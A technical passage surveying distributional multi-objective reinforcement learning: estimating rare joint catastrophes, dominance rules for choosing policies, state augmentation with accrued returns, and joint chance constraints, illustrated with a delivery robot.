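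The results of Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a joint critic could be used in safe reinforcement learning to estimate, at every state, how likely each action is to lead to a run that is both safe and successful. It is unknown whether this would help an agent find such runs in tasks where they are rare. If the agent has hardly ever produced one, the critic has few or no examples to learn from.

### Rare events

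Joint tail events are at most as likely as each of their conditions, and often much less likely. Under the Independent policy from the first section, a failed delivery and damage each have a probability of 0.1, but a failed delivery with damage has a probability of 0.01. Because joint tail events are rarer, their probabilities are harder to estimate, even by sampling from a perfect critic.

If an event has probability p, the number of times it occurs in m independent samples has mean pm and standard deviation √(mp(1 − p)). Dividing the second by the first gives the relative error of the estimated probability:

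√((1 − p) / (pm)).

With m = 100 samples, the estimated probability of a joint event with p = 0.01 has a relative error of about 100%, and there is a 37% chance that the event never occurs in the samples. The same samples estimate the probability of each marginal event, which is 10%, with a relative error of 30%. Reducing the relative error for the joint event to 10% takes about 10,000 samples. The average cost given a 1% event is also hard to estimate, because only about one sample in a hundred can be used.

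A critic that generates samples can produce 10,000 of them with little compute, but more samples reduce only the error from sampling the critic. The critic learned the probability of a catastrophe from transitions in its training data. If the data contain only four independent catastrophes, the estimated probability has a relative standard error of about 50%, no matter how many samples the critic generates.

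Some algorithms train the critic on costly transitions more often than they occur. OQ-SAC takes a quarter of each training batch from the 10% of stored transitions with the highest immediate cost, so these make up about 32.5% of the batch instead of 10%. This gives the critic more training on costly outcomes but can distort their probabilities. If the robot falls in 10% of its attempts to cross the yard, and the falls are exactly the costliest 10% of transitions, the critic would learn a fall probability of 0.325 unless the training loss corrects for the extra samples. If reward and cost both depend on whether the robot falls, this also distorts every joint quantity.

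Haußmann and Kandemir prove that when a critic has a fixed number of particles M and an event's probability p is below 1/(2M), the critic's estimate of p is either zero or more than twice the true value. With 200 particles and p = 0.001, the estimate is zero or at least 0.005.

The CVaR has the same problem. If none of the 200 particles represents the catastrophe, the estimated CVaR at 0.1% misses it. If one does, the CVaR at 0.5% is computed as if the whole worst 0.5% were catastrophic, although only a fifth of it is. Placing the particle in between makes both estimates wrong. They show that, for a return with one normal and one catastrophic outcome at opposite ends of the possible range, at least one of the two CVaR estimates is off by (D/2)(1 − 2pM) or more, where D is the largest possible distance between two returns. In this example, the error is at least 0.3D.

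Even with enough particles, a training loss based on the MMD gives the critic little reason to represent a rare event. Let P be the distribution of normal runs and Q the distribution of catastrophic ones, and suppose that a fraction e of runs is catastrophic. The true distribution is then (1 − e)P + eQ. The mean embedding of a mixture is the weighted average of its parts' embeddings, so a critic that represents only P has an error of exactly

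MMD(P, (1 − e)P + eQ) = e · MMD(P, Q).

Missing a catastrophe that occurs with probability e adds to the loss only e² times the squared distance between normal and catastrophic runs. At a probability of 1%, that is a ten-thousandth of the squared distance.

Suppose a normal run always returns (10, 0) and a catastrophe returns (0, 20). With the energy-distance kernel and α = 1, the squared MMD between these two outcomes is their Euclidean distance, 22.4. If a catastrophe has a 1% probability and the critic omits it, the critic's squared MMD from the true distribution is about 0.0022. In a task without catastrophes, a critic would have the same squared MMD if it placed all its particles at a reward of 10.0022 instead of 10. Yet omitting the catastrophe changes the estimated 1% CVaR of the score R − 0.5C from −10 to 10.

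In TD learning, the noise of one-sample targets makes the difference even harder to detect. If the catastrophe depends on the next state, each target is either entirely normal or entirely catastrophic. The average loss is about 0.2214 for a perfect critic and 0.2236 for one that omits the catastrophe, a difference of 1%. The expected gradient still points towards the right probability, so the critic can learn it eventually, but it needs many updates or small step sizes to average out the noise.

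Fitted likelihood estimation (Wu et al.) uses a maximum-likelihood loss, which is more sensitive to a model leaving out a rare catastrophe. If the model gives the catastrophe a probability of 0.0001 instead of the true 0.01, the average loss rises by about 65%, from 0.056 to 0.092. The loss requires a model that can compute probabilities, which a particle model can't.

The diffusion critic of Haußmann and Kandemir learns the gradient of the log density of noisy returns. Doubling the probability of a well-separated group of outcomes adds a constant to the log density there, which leaves the gradient within the group almost unchanged. With little noise, the gradient therefore contains almost no information about how likely each group is. They train at many noise levels because enough noise makes the groups overlap, and the gradient then depends on their relative probabilities.

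Because widely separated groups are still hard to learn this way, the algorithm chooses between its diffusion samples and its particles for each state and action. It sorts the particles into clusters and uses them if the smallest gap between clusters is more than six times the standard deviation of the widest cluster. A rare catastrophe far from all normal outcomes forms a separate cluster as soon as one particle represents it. The estimated probability of the catastrophe is then again a multiple of 1/M.

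## Choosing policies with a joint return distribution

Accurate joint return distributions for two policies are not enough to decide which one an operator should run, because two joint distributions, unlike two numbers, often have no order. For example, Together has more clean runs than Apart but a worse tail. To call one policy the best, the operator needs either a utility function (also called a scalarisation) or a dominance rule, which discards policies that no user of a certain kind would prefer.

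Many agents choose actions using only the mean returns. Debes and Tuytelaars fix a weight for each reward, take the mean of the learned joint distribution, and pass the weighted mean to a standard control algorithm. MD3QN's default rule is the same, with equal weights. These rules ignore risk. In a test problem from Haußmann and Kandemir, a safe action has a mean return of (2, 1) and a risky one has (2.1, 0.9). If the first reward gets more than half the weight, the weighted mean favours the risky action, however bad its tail is.

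### Averaging before or after applying the utility

*Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) describes a patient who wants a treatment to be both effective and comfortable. The patient's utility is the product of effectiveness and comfort, which favors balanced results. Treatment A gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and treatment B always gives (0.45, 0.45).

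| Treatment | Mean outcome | Utility of the mean outcome | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.2025 | 0.2025 |

The scalarised expected return (third column) favours A, while the expected scalarised return (last column) favours B. B is the better choice for a single treatment because A always fails on one of the two objectives. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gave an earlier example in which the policy with the higher mean in both objectives has a utility of zero in every run.

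*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* illustrates the choice between the two criteria with a power plant. If regulators limit its total emissions over a year, low-emission days can offset high-emission ones, and the scalarised expected return is appropriate. If they fine the plant for every day above a limit, the utility applies to each day separately, and the expected scalarised return is appropriate.

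### Dominance when the utility is unknown

The user's utility is often unknown during training, so the agent can learn a set of policies from which the user chooses later. The usual set is the Pareto front, which contains every policy whose mean vector is undominated, meaning no other policy's mean is at least as good in every component and better in at least one. Treatment B is not on the front because A has the higher mean in both components. The front can therefore omit the best policy for someone who will run a policy only once.

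*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* compares policies by their joint return distributions. For a vector v, let F(v) be the probability that every component of the return is at or below the matching component of v. One policy dominates another if its F is never higher than the other's and is lower for at least one v. The undominated policies form the expected scalarised return (ESR) set.

The paper's algorithm, MOTDRL, applies to bandits, problems with a single decision among several "arms". It counts how often each arm produces each return vector, adds a bonus for arms it has rarely tried, computes the undominated set and pulls a random arm from that set. In a test with five arms, it found the correct set of two after 100,000 pulls. One of the two returned (0, 1) with probability 0.4 and (5, 4) with probability 0.6, and the other returned (2, 0) with probability 0.7 and (4, 5) with probability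 0.3. The first has the higher mean on both objectives, so it is alone on the Pareto front. But a user who needs at least 2 on the first objective always gets it from the second arm and gets it only 60% of the time from the first.

This rule can still discard a policy that some users would prefer. Suppose each run of the delivery robot gets two scores, one for delivery and one for avoiding damage, each 1 if good and 0 if bad. The policy Together gives (1, 1) with probability 0.9 and (0, 0) with probability 0.1. The policy Apart gives (1, 1) with probability 0.8, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) with probability 0.1 each. Their functions F differ only where both components of v are at least 0 and below 1. There, F is 0.1 for Together and 0 for Apart, so Apart dominates. The ESR set therefore drops Together, although Together more often delivers without damage.

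*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* claims that the rule is valid for every increasing utility, but its proof assumes that the cross-derivative ∂²u/∂x₁∂x₂ is never positive, which means that an improvement in one objective is worth no more when the other is already good. Users with such a utility are called multivariate risk-averse. They prefer bad results to fall in different runs, as they do under Apart. Someone who counts only clean runs and the patient whose utility is a product both have the opposite preference. The paper also gives a second version of the rule, based on the probability that a return beats v, and treats the two versions as equivalent. Under the second version neither policy dominates, because both results are good with probability 0.9 under Together and 0.8 under Apart.

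Röpke and colleagues use a stricter rule, distributional dominance, which also requires the better policy to have at least one strictly better marginal distribution. Apart therefore does not dominate Together, because their marginals are equal. But if Apart's damage probability fell from 0.1 to 0.09, it would dominate Together, even though only 81% of its runs would be clean, compared with 90% of Together's. The policies that no other policy dominates form the distributional undominated set. Röpke and colleagues prove that this set contains the Pareto front and, for two objectives, the best policies for all multivariate risk-averse users, a class that does not include the patient in their own example.

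*Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang et al., 2023) uses an even stricter definition of dominance, in which one policy dominates another only if its expected utility is at least as high for every non-decreasing utility. For two policies with ten equally likely outcomes each, this means that the outcomes can be paired so that the dominant policy is at least as good in both components of every pair. No such pairing exists between Together and Apart in either direction, so both remain. The remaining policies are called distributionally Pareto-optimal. This rule never discards a policy that is the only best one for some non-decreasing utility, but it leaves the user with more policies to choose from.

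### Learning an undominated set

Röpke and colleagues' algorithm, DIMOQ, handles problems with several steps. For each state and action, it stores a set of joint return distributions, one for each way of continuing that it considers worth keeping. An update works as follows:

1. For each possible next state, pool the distributions of all its actions and remove the dominated ones.
2. Discount the remaining distributions and add the reward.
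3. For every way of picking one distribution per next state, mix the picked distributions using the transition probabilities.

Step 3 makes the sets grow quickly. With two next states and 20 distributions at each, one action has 400 mixtures. DIMOQ therefore rounds the distributions to three decimals and merges similar ones when a set exceeds a limit of 10 to 20 distributions, so it may miss some undominated policies.

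A second filter removes any policy that a random mixture of the others dominates. The policies left form the convex distributional undominated set, which still contains a best policy for every multivariate risk-averse user. The filter solves a linear program for each policy, with the mixture weights as unknowns. Röpke and colleagues tested both steps on randomly generated problems with two objectives, five for each size:

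| States, actions, steps | Undominated policies | Share left after second filter | Share on Pareto front | Time to run DIMOQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 3 | 13 | 96% | 40% | 1 minute |
| 10, 3, 5 | 372 | 61% | 6% | 1.8 hours |
| 15, 4, 7 | 639 | 53% | 3% | 17 hours |

Even after the second filter, the user would have to choose among more than 300 policies in the largest problems. These problems are tiny compared with an Atari game, and Röpke and colleagues name neural networks as the next step towards handling larger problems.

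### Why the state alone is not enough

If the utility is known, the agent needs only one policy, but a nonlinear utility creates a different difficulty. Suppose the delivery robot has a cost budget of 20 for the whole run, without discounting. The operator's utility is the total reward if the total cost stays within the budget, and 0 otherwise. At the last junction, the fast route always gives a reward of 10, and it costs 4 with probability 0.8 or 14 with probability 0.2. The slow route always gives a reward of 6 and costs 4.

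| Reward so far | Cost so far | Mean utility, fast route | Mean utility, slow route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 40 | 36 | Fast |
| 30 | 10 | 32 | 36 | Slow |
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 | Fast |

The state and the possible future returns are the same in every row. If the cost so far is 5, the fast route cannot exceed the budget. If it is 10, the fast route exceeds the budget a fifth of the time, and the robot then loses everything it has earned. That risk is worth taking if the robot has earned nothing, but not if it has earned 30.

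At this last decision, a joint critic that takes only the state and action as input is enough if the robot keeps running totals. The robot can add the totals to each stored return vector, apply the utility and average the results. This critic is not enough at earlier decisions, because the best route from the junction, and so the return, depends on the totals. If the robot reaches the junction with totals of (30, 5) on half of its visits and (30, 10) on the other half, the critic learns an even mix of returns from the fast and slow routes. That mix is wrong for both kinds of visit, and TD learning passes the error back to earlier states.

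### Adding accrued amounts to the state

The standard solution, state augmentation, adds the running totals to the state. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call these totals the stock. It is a vector c with one entry per reward or cost, and after a reward vector r it becomes

c′ = (c + r)/γ.

Dividing by γ ensures that, at every step t, the stock plus the future return equals γ⁻ᵗ times the sum of the initial stock and the full return. The agent can therefore work with the stock and the future return as if it were still at the start. The initial stock can also encode a budget. If the cost entry starts at −20, the run exceeds its budget of 20 exactly when the cost entry plus the future cost is positive. Without discounting, a robot that has incurred a cost of 10 has a cost entry of −10, and a further cost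 of 14 takes it 4 over budget.

The drawback is the size of the new state space. With 20 grid values per stock entry, 100 states become 2,000 with one entry, 40,000 with two and 800,000 with three. Discounting makes this worse because the stock grows at every step. With γ = 0.9, an entry of −20 reaches about −2,060 after 44 steps, even without any cost. A neural network avoids the table, but it still needs training data that covers enough combinations of state and stock. Ávila Pires and colleagues' agent, DηN, passes the stock through one linear layer and adds the result to the image features. In the Atari game Pong, they could make a single trained agent reach different target scores by changing its initial stock.

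The agent does not always need to track every component. If the utility is the reward minus 10 times the amount over budget, the reward so far adds the same constant to every action's value. With a cost so far of 10, the fast route is worth 10 − 10 × 0.2 × 4 = 2 and the slow route 6, whatever the robot has earned, so the agent only needs to track the cost.

Similarly, one entry is enough to maximise the CVaR of a fixed score such as reward minus half the cost. If G is the total score, its CVaR in the worst fraction τ of cases is

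max over c of ( −c + (1/τ) E[min(c + G, 0)] ).

For the ten return vectors in the previous section and τ = 0.2, the maximum is at c = 0 and equals 0 + (1/0.2) × (−1.3) = −6.5, the same CVaR as before. For each initial stock c, the agent maximises the expected value of min(c + G, 0), and a search over c then finds the best initial stock. Bäuerle and Ott introduced this method in 2011, and Ávila Pires and colleagues carry it out with return distributions.

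### Control without a joint critic

Cai and colleagues' algorithm, DPMORL, augments the state with accrued rewards but trains only an ordinary agent. Let z be the discounted vector return so far and f the utility. After each step t, the agent receives the scalar reward

γ⁻ᵗ ( f(z after the step) − f(z before the step) ).

In the discounted sum of these rewards, the factors γᵗ and γ⁻ᵗ cancel, and each intermediate utility is added once and subtracted once. The sum is therefore f(final z) − f(0), and maximising its mean maximises the expected scalarised return. In the robot example, a run that has earned 30 and then breaks the budget gets a final reward of −30. No critic has to learn a joint distribution, because the state already contains both the reward and cost totals for the same run.

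DPMORL creates 20 utility functions, each a neural network with non-negative weights, so that more of any objective never lowers the utility. Cai and colleagues train each function to differ from its nearest neighbour in value and in slope. They then train one policy per function, for 10 million steps each. They add a small linear term to make the functions strictly increasing, because they prove that a policy with the highest expected utility under such a function is distributionally Pareto-optimal.

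"Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning" compared its method, DPMORL, with four methods that learn policies for different weighted sums of mean returns. For each of 100 random constraints on the return, it measured the highest probability of meeting the constraint among the policies each method learned. On a simulated hopping robot, the average was 0.76 for DPMORL and 0.47 for the best alternative, and on a running robot it was 0.82 compared with 0.64. The differences were small in two grid problems (0.90 compared with 0.85, and 0.67 compared with 0.65), and in a mountain-car task DPMORL tied with two other methods at 1.00. The other methods used neither nonlinear utilities nor accrued returns in the state, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

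A joint critic is more useful when the objective may change after training. Ávila Pires and colleagues extend generalised policy improvement to this case by storing each policy's return distribution for every combination of state and stock. The method's guarantee then also covers new objectives other than mean returns, under the conditions below.

### What distributional dynamic programming guarantees

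Earlier proofs for stock covered a single reward, and Ávila Pires and colleagues extend them to vectors. Their distributional value iteration stores a return distribution for every combination of state and stock. In each iteration it picks the action that gives the stock plus the return the best distribution, according to an objective K, which assigns a number to each distribution. If every run lasts at most n steps, n iterations give an optimal policy. For discounted runs without a fixed end, the gap between the optimal value and the value of the stored distributions after n iterations is at most

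L γⁿ D,

where D is the largest Wasserstein distance between the initial table and the true return distributions of any policy, and L limits how fast K can change with that distance. The comparison includes policies that use the whole history, so the agent needs to remember only the stock.

The guarantees depend on three conditions. First, K must be indifferent to mixtures, meaning that if it ranks one table's distribution at least as high as another's in every situation, it must also do so when the situation is random. Every expected utility satisfies this, but CVaR does not, so the method has to handle CVaR through the formula with c. Second, discounting two distributions must not reverse their order. The robot's budget utility meets this condition because the limit is in the stock. If either of these two conditions fails, there are problems where picking the best action at every step gives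 a suboptimal policy. The third condition applies only to discounted runs without a fixed end, where the finite limit L must exist.

The probability of staying within a budget has no such limit, because going over by any amount counts as a complete failure. Ávila Pires and colleagues give an example in which an agent tries to maximize the probability of a positive return. It can collect a reward of 1 and stop, or wait and receive nothing. The discounted reward is still positive after any finite delay, so waiting one more step always looks as good as stopping. Value iteration can then produce a policy that never collects the reward.

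Weighted sums of shortfalls below target and amounts over budget satisfy all three conditions, and so does the Euclidean distance between the vector return and a target vector. The weighted sums depend only on the marginal distributions, but the distance depends on the joint distribution. For discounted runs without a fixed end, any objective that satisfies the first and third conditions is an expected utility. If the objective also satisfies the second, an ordinary agent can optimise it with a reward like DPMORL's. When runs have a fixed maximum length, the distributional method can also optimise objectives that are not expected utilities, such as one that treats any chance of a negative return as equally unacceptable.

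### Joint chance constraints

The requirement that the robot deliver its package and stay within budget in at least 95% of runs is a joint chance constraint. *Decision-Scaled Scenario Approach for Rare Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2026) gives the general form,

P(gᵢ ≤ 0 for all i) ≥ 1 − ε,

where each gᵢ measures by how much an outcome violates requirement i. This is the same as a single constraint on the largest gᵢ. For the robot, that would be the larger of its shortfall in reward and its excess cost. One scalar distribution would then be enough to check the requirement, but the larger of two totals is not a sum over steps, so an agent still needs the stock to learn it.

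In control theory, the constraint is usually joint over time and requires a system to stay within its limits along the whole path. By Boole's inequality, the probability of at least one violation is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, so the traditional method splits a 5% risk limit over 100 steps into 0.05% per step. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) notes that the best policy can depend on the history, and that recent papers handle this by augmenting the state. Boole's inequality can also be used to split the risk between reward and cost, but the resulting limits can be too strict. If the robot misses 4% of its deliveries and exceeds its budget in the same runs, it meets the 95% requirement but fails a 2.5% limit on each.

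*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) reports that standard controllers under a chance constraint sometimes violate constraints to reduce cost, because failed runs can have low costs. In one simulated environment, the standard policy's average cost was 0.96 in unsafe runs and 16.38 in safe ones. The proposed alternative optimises cost only over runs that satisfy the constraints, and again uses an augmented state. Its average cost was 6.85 in unsafe runs and 16.23 in safe ones. Over all runs, the averages were 9.84 for the standard policy and 12.53 for the alternative, which implies that about 40% of runs were unsafe under both. The standard policy's overall average is lower only because its unsafe runs had such low costs.
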